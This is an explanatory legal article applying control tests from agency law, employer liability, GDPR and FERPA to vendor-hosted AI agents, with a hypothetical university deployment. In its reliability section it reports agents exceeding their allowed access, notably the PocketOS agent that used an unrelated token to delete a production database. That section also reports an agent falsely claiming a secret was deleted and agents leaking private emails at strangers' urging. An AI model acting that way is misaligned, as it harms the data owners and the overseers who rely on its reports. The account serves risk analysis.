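# Legal tests of control over contractors, applied to AI agents built and updated by someone else

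## AI agents built by others, and two ways the law uses control

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that takes a goal and carries out steps towards it with tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Organisations increasingly run AI agents that another company built, hosts and keeps updating. The organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes is the deployer, and the company that builds, hosts or updates it is the vendor. If the agent harms someone, or a regulator wants to know who was in charge of the data, the legal outcome depends heavily on how much control the deployer had over the agent.

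Lawyers have long dealt with this problem when people or firms, rather than software, do the work. Four bodies of law contain a test of control over someone who acts for you: agency law, employer liability, the data-processor rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the school-official exception in the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the main US student-privacy law. None of them was written with AI agents in mind, but a 2026 overview by the law firm Baker McKenzie found few US statutes or court decisions that mention AI agents explicitly, so lawyers mostly have to rely on the older tests for now.

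Definitions of an AI agent vary. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks with the designs of six leading developers and found technical inaccuracies in every definition. Some bodies also separate "AI agents" from "agentic AI". In the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, the second term generally means several coordinated agents working over longer periods with minimal supervision. That distinction matters little to the law of control. It matters more that agents can work out for themselves how to do a task, a feature that both legal scholars and computer scientists identify. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes systems that can plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, say that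 the human specifies the ends and the system chooses the means. For example, an agent told to book a flight that lands before a daughter's recital can work out how to do so. Several of the legal tests depend on who decides how the work gets done, so they are awkward to apply to software that chooses its own means.

### A university and its student-services agent

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a private US university accepts federal funds and recruits students in the EU. It uses a vendor's AI agent for student services, which answers 20,000 requests a month. The agent reads student records, sends email and can waive fees of up to $500. The vendor hosts the agent and can update it whenever it chooses.

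Each of these facts makes some area of law relevant. The FERPA regulations, as published in the eCFR, apply to any institution that provides education to students and receives money under a programme of the US Secretary of Education. Student aid such as Pell Grants counts, and the rules then cover the whole institution, according to later paragraphs of the regulation reproduced by FindLaw. FERPA can therefore apply to a private university, including offices that do not handle federal money. If the university recruits in the EU, the GDPR can apply to applicants there. The emails and fee waivers raise questions of agency law because students will rely on them. If one of those emails causes harm, there is also the question of whether the university is liable for it much as it would be for a clerk's carelessness.

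Twenty thousand requests a month is about 27 an hour, day and night, which is more than a small office could read carefully. If the agent granted a full $500 waiver on one request in a hundred, it would give away $100,000 a month. Most of whatever control the university has must therefore come from limits and instructions it sets beforehand and from checking a sample of requests afterwards.

The vendor can also update the agent. Suppose the university tests the agent through August and is satisfied, and in September the vendor replaces the underlying model. The contract and the web page students see stay the same, but the university is now running a model it has never tested.

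### The parties behind the agent

"The vendor" is often shorthand for several firms. Cheong and colleagues distinguish the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, and the developer that builds the surrounding software, or "harness". Each shapes what the agent does, as do the suppliers of the tools it calls. In their account, all these parties are in the background when a user types a request, and in a human relationship that user would be the person the agent works for.

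That fits a consumer booking a flight, but it fits the university less well, because the student who types the request did not deploy the agent. An account of organisational deployment should include the deployer as a separate party, between the developer and the user.

| Party | What it does | In the university example |
|---|---|---|
| Model trainer | Trains the language model, which fixes much of the agent's general behaviour | The vendor, or a company that supplies it |
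| Host | Runs the agent on its servers and decides which version is live | The vendor |
| Agent developer | Builds the software around the model: standing instructions, tools, memory | The vendor |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work and gives it access to records, email and fee waivers | The university |
| User | Makes requests | Students |
| Outsider | Has no part in running the agent, but may suffer harm from it | A parent, or a student whose record reaches the wrong person |

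The same person can belong in different rows for different requests. A student who asks the agent about a late fee is a user. If the agent answers by emailing her a classmate's transcript, the classmate is an outsider for that request, even if he used the agent the day before.

Cheong and colleagues find that control over the agent is spread across the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), standing instructions, tools, safety filters and the code that runs the whole system, none of which the end user can see or change. The university has more control than a consumer because it negotiates a contract and decides what to connect the agent to, but it does not train the model or choose when to replace it.

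This matters more when a party upstream wants something different from what the university wants. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that uses instructions hidden from the user to make a shopping agent favour retailers who share revenue with the developer. The round-up also describes work by the law professor Christina Lee, who calls such developers "shadow principals", meaning parties with a lasting but hidden influence over the agent and no settled place in agency law. A university's vendor could similarly have the agent nudge students with unpaid fees towards a lender that pays the vendor a commission.

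Outsiders can also gain some control. An AI agent processes all the text it receives in the same way and cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's. Cheong and colleagues report experiments by Shapira and colleagues in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent. An agent that reads student records and sends email could disclose those records in the same way.

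### Control that creates liability, and control that lets data move

The four bodies of law use control for two purposes. In agency law and employer liability, control helps make one party responsible for what another does. In the data-processor rules and the school-official exception, control is a condition for handing over personal data on the terms that an organisation outsourcing its work normally wants.

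In one sentence each, the tests are these:

- **Agency law:** under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts widely follow, one person (the legal agent) acts for another (the principal) when both agree to it and the principal has control.
- **Employer liability**, also known as respondeat superior: an employer answers for the torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment, and an employee here is someone whose manner and means of work the employer controls or has the right to control.
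- **Data-processor rules:** a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, may give the data to a processor, which handles them on the controller's behalf and on its instructions.
- **School-official exception:** according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?*, a school may share student records with an outside contractor that does work the school would otherwise give to employees, provided that, among other conditions, the school has direct control over how the contractor uses and maintains them.

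The first two tests give a cautious deployer a reason to avoid controlling how its vendor works. A business usually isn't liable for the torts of an independent contractor, someone hired to produce a result who decides how to produce it. In some places, control is the main factor. Potts, in *Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering, Inc. and the Role of Control in Vicarious Liability*, describes how the Arizona Supreme Court adopted the *Restatement* and so made control the primary test of whether an employer is vicariously liable, meaning liable for another's wrong without being at fault itself. A lawyer in Arizona who considered only tort claims might well advise the university to tell the vendor what it wants and leave the methods to the vendor.

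Under FERPA, the same lawyer would have to advise the opposite. Without direct control over the vendor's use of student records, the university cannot rely on the school official exception, and would need the students' consent or another exception before the agent could open a file. The exception covers a wide range of contractors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* recounts how a 2008 amendment formalized what schools had already been doing with technology providers, bus companies and cafeteria operators. The GDPR is slightly different, since one controller can lawfully pass data to another. But a vendor that starts using the records for its own purposes, such as retraining its models, is no longer just carrying out the university's instructions, and that further use needs its own justification.

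So a deployer may want little control under one rule and need a great deal under another. For an ordinary contractor the conflict is mild, because direct control under FERPA concerns records, while the employment test concerns the manner and means of the work. A school can dictate how a shredding company handles its files and let the company choose its own trucks and drivers. But reading and using records is most of what the university's agent does, so an instruction about which records it may open before it answers a question about a fee is also an instruction about how to answer the question. The university can hardly satisfy FERPA without some say over how the agent does its job, and a claimant's lawyer would surely point this out. That does not make the vendor an employee, but it makes the hands-off arrangement hard to maintain.

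Keeping a distance from the vendor's methods does not remove all risk either, because employment and agency are separate tests and a hirer can meet one without meeting the other. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Tenth Circuit Remands Breach of Contract Claims Alleged by Migrant Workers* summarises a 2020 federal appeal in which the court held that an agricultural business was not a joint employer with its contractor, because it had never employed the workers who sued it. The business could still be accountable if the contractor was its legal agent, and the court revived two of the claims on that ground. Baker McKenzie describes a California statute that bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability, or point to the fault of others.

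### The vendor or the software as the contractor

All four tests apply to someone who does work for someone else. It is obvious who that is when the contractor is human, but with an AI agent it could be either the vendor company that supplies the service or the software itself, treated as if it were a worker.

Of the vendor and its AI agent, only the vendor is a legal person. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that an organisation can be a legal agent but that a machine or computer program cannot, even when it serves as an intermediary. The *Restatement* agrees, in a comment quoted by Kolt: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, also rejects the idea of agentic systems as legal entities, and adds that organisations may still try to blame these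 systems for errors.

Scholars disagree more than the textbooks do about whether software can be a legal agent. Kolt points out that the words "at present" in the *Restatement* leave room for a different rule later, and that it cites only one article in support while passing over earlier work on the other side. Matthew Scherer, who disagrees with the *Restatement*, observes that agency law has always allowed for legal agents who use their own discretion and sometimes defy their instructions, as AI agents sometimes do. Simon Chesterman has a good reply. A principal is not liable for acts beyond a legal agent's authority, so treating the software as a legal agent could free the deployer from liability in the very cases where the software did something nobody asked for.

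For now, the software can be treated as the contractor only by analogy. The analogy is still worth trying, because testing the vendor and testing the software can lead to different answers on the same facts. The vendor looks independent because it serves many customers, runs its own servers and changes its product when it chooses, so someone who tests only the vendor will probably conclude that the university controls very little. The software looks much more like a junior clerk in the student-services office. It sends the university's email and applies the university's fee policy, with authority to waive no more than $500, so someone who tests only the software may conclude that the university controls nearly everything.

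The choice is narrower under the two data rules. The Spanish data-protection authority's guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026), treats an AI agent as a means of processing. If another company supplies the whole agent as a service and personal data pass through it on the controller's behalf, that company is the processor. FERPA's exception covers a "contractor, consultant, volunteer, or other party" to whom a school has outsourced work (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015), and software is none of these. Under both rules the vendor must pass the test, although the evidence will mostly be about what the software does with the records.

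Agency law and employer liability leave more room for dispute. If a program is an instrument of the person who uses it, we need to know who that person is. The user was easy to identify when a business bought a program and ran it on its own machines. Here, the university uses the agent to answer its students, but the vendor runs it continuously and can change it overnight. The *Restatement*'s comment does not settle whether the user is the university, the vendor, or both.

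## Listing what the deployer and the vendor can each change or stop

Each of the four tests starts from facts about who can alter the agent and who can stop it, so a deployer can list those facts once, in a control inventory, and use it for all four. The deployer should check the running system before the contract, because a contract may grant a power that the system has no setting for. The inventory should also include unused powers, since under some of the tests a right to control counts even if nobody exercises it.

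The procedure has six steps.

1. Write down every firm between the student and the model, and the exact model version that is live today. Microsoft advises its cloud customers to record the upgrade policy, the fallback, the retirement stage and a named owner as well.
2. For each item in the tables below, write down who can change it today without asking anyone, and what the evidence is: a setting, a contract clause or a vendor's document.
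3. Note whether the other party would learn of a change, and whether it would learn before or after the change took effect.
4. Note whether the other party could reverse the change or get round it.
5. Try out each power the deployer is supposed to have. Revoke a credential in a test environment, ask the vendor for last Tuesday's log, and time both.
6. Date the inventory. Redo it whenever the vendor announces a change, and every few months in any case, because some changes come without an announcement.

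Suppose the university's vendor rents the language model from a separate company and reaches it through an API, the interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The university then depends on a company with which it has no contract.

| University's side | How it works | Can the vendor see or override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Text that the model receives before every request, such as "waive no fee twice in one term" | Sees it, and can add text of its own that the university cannot read |
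| Tools and credentials | The university issues the keys to student records, email and the fee ledger | Uses the keys, but cannot widen them or revive them after the university revokes them |
| Spending limits | The fee ledger rejects any waiver above $500 | Cannot override a limit in the university's ledger; can override one in the agent's software |
| Human approval | The agent prepares an action and a member of staff releases it | Can remove the step if its own software holds the action; cannot if the university's system does |
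| Logs | The ledger, mail server and records system record what the agent did | Cannot alter these; keeps a separate log of requests and answers, and decides how much of it to share |
| Shut-off | The university revokes the keys and takes the agent off its website | Cannot override it |
| Version pinning | A setting fixes the model version until the university agrees to a change | Operates the setting, so it can override it |

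| Vendor's side | How it works | Can the university see or override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Set in training; only the model company can change them | No |
| Training | The model company chooses the data and methods | Sees only what the company publishes; may be able to keep its own records out |
| Hidden instructions | The vendor's text, which reaches the model along with the university's | Only if the vendor discloses it |
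| Safety filters | Separate software blocks some requests or answers | Sees a refusal, but not the rule behind it, and cannot switch the filter off |
| Routing between models | Software picks the model that answers each request | Sees the choice only if the vendor passes it on |
| Updates | A new version replaces the old one | Can delay a model update if it has a pin |
| Retirement | The model company switches an old version off | Gets notice at best, and cannot prevent it |

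### Where a limit sits

The university could write the $500 cap on waivers into the agent's standing instructions, which the model will usually follow, or have the fee ledger reject any larger waiver that arrives with the agent's key. The written cap may stop working if the vendor later swaps the model or edits the instructions. The ledger will still reject waivers over $500 from the agent, because it belongs to the university.

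The same goes for human approval. If one request in a hundred leads to a waiver, the agent proposes 200 waivers a month, or about seven a day, and a clerk could approve each one from a queue in the ledger. There are too many requests for a clerk to approve every other action as well, so the university has to choose which actions need approval. Waivers and emails with attachments are the obvious candidates.

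Instructions remain useful for what a ledger can't check, such as tone or which policy to explain first. They can also change while the agent is working. In May 2026, Anthropic began letting developers using its Claude Opus 4.8 model insert new system instructions partway through a conversation. Lawyers call directions given after work has begun "interim instructions." The university should find out whether its vendor's product allows them, and who can give them.

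The university can use its own systems' logs to prove what the agent did, but no setting will let it log the full reasoning that came before. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, developers can get either a summary of Claude Fable 5's reasoning or nothing, so nobody outside the model company will have the full version.

### Version pinning, updates and retirement

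The inventory lists pinning among the university's powers, but the model company offers it to whoever calls the model, which here is the vendor. The university has a pin only if the vendor agrees to set one and not change it.

Pinning a model also doesn't fix everything that affects the agent's answers. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises to keep a model's weights and configuration the same for the lifetime of its ID, and to give any updated version a new ID. But it can still change the software around the model: the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which turns the model's probabilities into words. It warns that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. So the vendor could truthfully tell the university in October that it was running the same model as in August, even though the agent was answering some students differently.

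A model provider can also remove settings. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary, or two related settings. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* suggests guiding the model with prompts instead. A vendor that had lowered the temperature to make answers more uniform would have to ask for uniformity in the prompt.

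Microsoft's cloud customers can set a deployment to upgrade whenever a new default version arrives, to upgrade only when its current version expires, or never to upgrade automatically. With automatic upgrades off, the deployment stops working on the day Microsoft retires the model. Unless the vendor tests a replacement and migrates in time, it must accept either an outage or an untested model. The outage is probably better for an agent that can waive fees and email student records.

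Some products let a vendor pin very little. Microsoft's model router picks a model for each request from a pool, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft refreshes the pool automatically while the address that developers call stays the same. Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer quoted by InfoQ, points out that a new model in the pool can change which tools an agent selects and how often it refuses, even if the response format stays the same. By default the router draws on every supported model, so a vendor that wants stability has to narrow the pool itself.

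Pinning an agent to a model version works only until that version is retired. The notice customers get depends on which company serves the model, as the published terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the cloud host DigitalOcean show.

| Service | Notice |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, publicly released models | At least 60 days before retirement |
| OpenAI's API, generally available models | At least six months, or less if safety or compliance requires it |
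| OpenAI's API, preview models | Possibly as little as two weeks |
| Microsoft's platform, new default version | At least two weeks before the switch |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days before retirement, though it may follow the model company's dates instead |

A vendor can give less notice than its general policy states. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Anthropic gave almost exactly its minimum notice for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing on 23 November 2026 that it would retire the model 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. A university that depended on that model would have to test a replacement around final exams and the winter break.

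A vendor can also retire the same model at different times for different customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app on 13 February, 15 days later. According to OpenAI's help pages, business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April, but only in custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT). Developers can use it through the API until January 2027.

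A company that hosts a model can stop offering it before the model's maker retires it. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists 30 November 2026 as the end of Claude Fable 5 on that company's service, while Anthropic says it will not retire the model before 9 June 2027. The university's inventory should therefore list the date set by whichever firm serves the model to the university's vendor.

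### Vendor-side routing: the launch of Claude Fable 5

A model company can change which model answers a request without updating anything. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had made generally available, with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If they flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also flagged some harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

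If each of the university's requests were its own session, 5% would be 1,000 a month. A student-services office should see far fewer, since students rarely ask it about malware. It could still see some because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and connected data sources, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. For example, a question about a late fee might trigger the classifiers if the student attached a toxicology syllabus.

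In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to another model is on by default, and the user can turn it off. Developers who build on the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they can accept whichever model Anthropic recommends for that kind of refusal or choose up to three from a permitted list. Either way, the response includes the name of the model that answered. After a switch, later messages in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour.

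The university's vendor can therefore know which model answered each request, and has some influence over which model is used. The university knows only what the vendor tells it, so it should ask for the model's name in every log entry.

The launch also changed the data terms. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, for safety purposes only, and offered no zero-retention option. This belongs in the inventory because, under the data rules, it matters who decides how long student records stay on someone else's servers.

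Three days later, on 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on 1 July under the same model name, but with a stricter cybersecurity classifier that flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Pinning the model version would not have kept the service running during those 19 days or preserved the old classifier afterwards. Only a classifier's refusal triggers Anthropic's built-in fallbacks, so they do not cover server errors or overloads. A vendor that wanted to keep answering students needed its own way to switch to another model.

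### Whether the agent follows its instructions

The power to instruct an agent does not guarantee that it will do as instructed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurements of this gap. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, with refunds, bookings and cancellations, which is close to what the university's agent does. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

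Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways without changing the meaning, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed data formats. They scored repeatability on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

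Repeatability was low across all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose a great deal. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. This is a problem for a deployer that controls its agent mainly through written instructions. If the university's staff improve the wording of a rule, the agent might apply it less often than before.

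The results on rule-breaking are more encouraging. On the customer-service tasks, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious breaches were rare. The most common breach in every model was a wrong charge or refund, which a cap in the ledger would limit. The researchers used a language model to judge the breaches and ran each set of tasks with only one kind of surrounding software, so another vendor's agent could do better or worse. Even an agent that obeyed a rule in 99% of requests would break it 200 times a month at the university.

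Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their tests, whereas Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested almost only such attacks in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email accounts, chat channels, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four agents ran on the open-weights model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner with full administrative control. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

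Cheong and colleagues' account of 124 leaked emails merges two of these tests. In the first, an agent gave the sender, subject and internal ID of 124 messages to a researcher who was not its owner. When the researcher asked for contents, it gave the text of nine emails unrelated to the researcher. The Social Security number came from the second test, on a different agent. That agent refused a direct request for the number but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the whole email.

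The danger in that second test could also arise at a university, where an agent might refuse to tell a student a classmate's grade and then forward the email that contains it. Giving the agent a credential that opens only the logged-in student's records would prevent much of this, however the request was worded.

Another case shows that an agent's report of its own work is no substitute for logs such as a mail server's records. A researcher pressed an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

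These cases show that such failures can happen, but the researchers say they weren't trying to estimate how often. The agents also had far more freedom than a sensible vendor would allow, with unrestricted tools and permission to edit their own operating instructions. Still, the agents obeyed strangers even though their owners held nearly every power in the university's half of the inventory.

### The PocketOS deletion

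In April 2026 an agent did serious damage without any attacker. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted the day after the incident, that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single API call to Railway, the firm that hosted them. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to 24 April.

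The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that, to do this, the agent searched the company's code and found a token, a credential for software, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but according to an account on bubbles.town, it could also delete live data without confirmation. Railway stored the backups in the volume that the agent deleted.

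Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy until Railway recovered the lost data from off-site backups. Crane also writes that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had violated. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* warns that some of the details come from the chatbot itself. Text a model generates afterwards is poor evidence of why it acted. But if Crane is right that the agent had safety rules, instructions alone did not stop it.

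A narrower token that could only edit domains would have prevented the database's deletion. A human approval step would also have worked, provided that Railway's system enforced it and the agent could not skip it. The other powers in the inventory would have done little. Nobody can reach a shut-off within nine seconds of a mistake they have not yet noticed, and logs help only afterwards. Pinning was irrelevant, since an update is not the cause in any of these accounts.

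PocketOS held only some of the powers that could have prevented the loss. It could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, though The Verge reports that the company had not realised how much access the token gave. Railway controlled how much access the token gave and whether there was a confirmation step. ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token* reports that Railway has since patched its API. An inventory that listed only the deployer, the agent's developer and the model company would have left out Railway, the firm best placed to prevent the loss.

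The university should therefore add its suppliers of email, student records and payments to the list, and check what each credential allows. The simplest way is to log in to a test copy of each system with the agent's key and try things the agent should not be able to do, such as opening the disciplinary file of a student who has never used the service, or waiving $501.

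## Agency law: deciding who is the principal and what it has authorised

Suppose the student-services agent emails a student to say that the university has waived her late fee. Whether the university must honour the waiver depends first on whether anyone is acting as its legal agent. The control inventory contains most of the facts needed to decide that. The answer also depends on what the university has authorised, or has led students to believe it has authorised.

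### The four elements of agency

Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency by four elements. The principal shows that it wants someone to act for it (assent), and that person agrees or starts doing the work (consent). The person must also act on the principal's behalf and be subject to its control.

*Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) treats all four elements as part of the definition of agency, so a relationship that lacks any one of them is not agency. DeMott was the *Restatement*'s Reporter, or chief drafter.

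Companies can usually show assent and consent with a signed service contract. The contract need not use the word "agent", and a clause denying any agency does not settle the matter, since most US courts look at how the relationship works. Courts may still give such a clause some weight. DeMott describes a dispute under Minnesota law, *New Millennium Consulting v. United Healthcare Services*, in which a federal appeals court did so, but the court also found that the customer had no control over the company it had hired, so the disclaimer matched the facts.

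Acting on someone's behalf means representing them to others. A firm that sells a university a printer does not represent the university, however carefully it follows the order. A legal agent can change the principal's legal position, according to a summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), and owes the principal loyalty in return.

The duty of loyalty covers only the work done as an agent. A stockbroker who lends a client money to buy shares is the client's agent for the purchase but an ordinary creditor for the loan. As a creditor, the broker can sell the shares to recover the debt even if the client objects. Similarly, the university's vendor might be the university's legal agent when its service answers students, and an ordinary supplier when it decides which model to buy next year.

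### What counts as control

Control is the element of agency that is hard to establish for an AI vendor. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the sponsors of a California ballot measure against same-sex marriage wanted to defend it on appeal, partly on the ground that they were agents of the state's people. The US Supreme Court disagreed because nobody controlled the sponsors. They decided for themselves which arguments to make and, in words that DeMott quotes, "answer to no one".

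The *Restatement*'s official comments make the control requirement easier to meet than it sounds. Under comment c to section 1.01, a principal that never uses its right of control still has it. The university therefore has that right if it may rewrite the agent's standing instructions, even if it never does so after launch. The right also need not cover everything the legal agent does, and the same comment allows a principal to have no say over "the agent's exercise of professional judgment". For example, a client can tell a lawyer not to file a claim even though the client cannot dictate the lawyer's reading of the law.

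Comment f adds that the principal can give interim instructions, which separates a principal from an ordinary customer. Anyone who buys a service can specify beforehand what they want, and DeMott explains that setting limits on a provider's choices is not control for this purpose. A principal must also be able to change its instructions later.

The decision in *Johnson v. Priceline.com* (2013) depended on that difference. Priceline let customers bid for a hotel room by date, area and star rating without choosing the hotel. It accepted a bid only if it could get a room for less, and it kept the margin without telling the customer. Some customers sued, arguing that Priceline was their agent and had made a secret profit. The court held that Priceline was not their agent, because once customers had bid, they had no further say over how it found the room or what it paid. The transaction was also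 nearly instantaneous, which left no time to give instructions.

A vendor's lawyer could cite *Priceline* because an AI agent also answers a student in seconds. But the university's relationship with its vendor lasts for months and covers 20,000 requests a month. The university can change an instruction between requests, whereas a Priceline customer dealt with a single booking.

Courts disagree about how much control agency requires. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, quotes the Tenth Circuit's view, in the 2020 farm-labour appeal, that agency needs only a "minimal level of control", far less than employment requires. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.4 Agent and Principal*, is stricter. It defines an agent by control, or the right to control, over the "manner and means" of the work, the phrase the *Restatement* reserves for employees. California decisions collected in Justia's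 *CACI No. 3705. Existence of “Agency” Relationship Disputed* accept an unused right of control, but the right must cover the relevant part of the agent's day-to-day operations. A minimal right of control may therefore not be enough to establish agency for a deployer on the West Coast.

### Why the software is not the legal agent

The *Restatement*'s definition of agency requires two persons, and software is not a person in law. An AI agent cannot consent to act for the university as section 1.01 requires, even if it replies "I'd be happy to help". If its disloyalty harmed the university, the university would have nobody to sue.

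A deployer cannot escape responsibility for the software's acts on that ground, however, because US law has another way to attribute them to the deployer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, uses "electronic agent" to mean a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. The drafters' comments treat it as a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the result. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms.

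The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is narrower. It prevents anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Whether the action is attributable depends on other law. Attributing the emails to the university should be easy, because they come from its address and deal with its fees, and a student may never learn that a vendor exists.

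UETA's rule on mistakes mostly helps the student. Someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can sometimes undo the result if the program gave no chance to correct the error. If the university's agent makes the error, the university has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. That law could help the university against a student who plainly knew the offer was wrong, but much less against one who had no reason to suspect it.

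These statutes deal with transactions and do not make the vendor company anyone's agent. The leading US case on whether a vendor can be an agent concerns hiring.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

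The federal laws Mobley relied on prohibit discrimination by employers, and define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Workday argued that it only sold software. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument for the time being in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has handed it a function employers traditionally perform. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had done this, because the software recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employers' own criteria.

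Judge Lin looked at what function Workday performed and paid little attention to how. One precedent was *Spirt*, in which a pension administrator had used mortality tables that produced lower payments for women. The appeals court had not asked whether people or machines ran the calculations. Judge Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from people, since otherwise a company could avoid the law by automating the same discrimination.

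At the hearing, the judge asked Workday to consider a vendor that designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so without agency liability it seemed that nobody would be liable. This resembles the case of a vendor that steers students towards a favoured lender through instructions that a university could not see.

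This ruling only allowed the case to continue. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. The surviving claims were for disparate impact, which concerns practices that look neutral but fall harder on a protected group.

In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective, which applicants aged 40 and over could choose to join. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains how the court separated Workday's conduct from its customers'. An employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40 does not turn the spreadsheet's maker into its agent. The collective therefore covers applicants whom Workday's own AI features processed, but not those whom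 an employer screened only on criteria it had picked itself. In July 2025 the court added features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought after the case began.

The case has grown since, though the theory of agency has changed little:

- **6 March 2026:** the court upheld job applicants' right to bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination. It dismissed the California claims of people living elsewhere, but let them try again. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up the order as "not much, carry on".
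- **27 March 2026:** the plaintiffs filed a new complaint. According to Chang, it describes Workday as an agent "exercising delegated authority over the hiring process", including ranking and filtering applicants.
- **22 June 2026:** the court let the revived California claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report its holding that an agent is directly liable under California law for its own part in the discrimination, so Workday's liability does not hang on its customers'.
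- **July 2026:** the court found that Workday did not possess its customers' applicant data, even though the data sat on its servers. Customers keep the data in password-protected accounts that their contracts stop Workday from freely opening.

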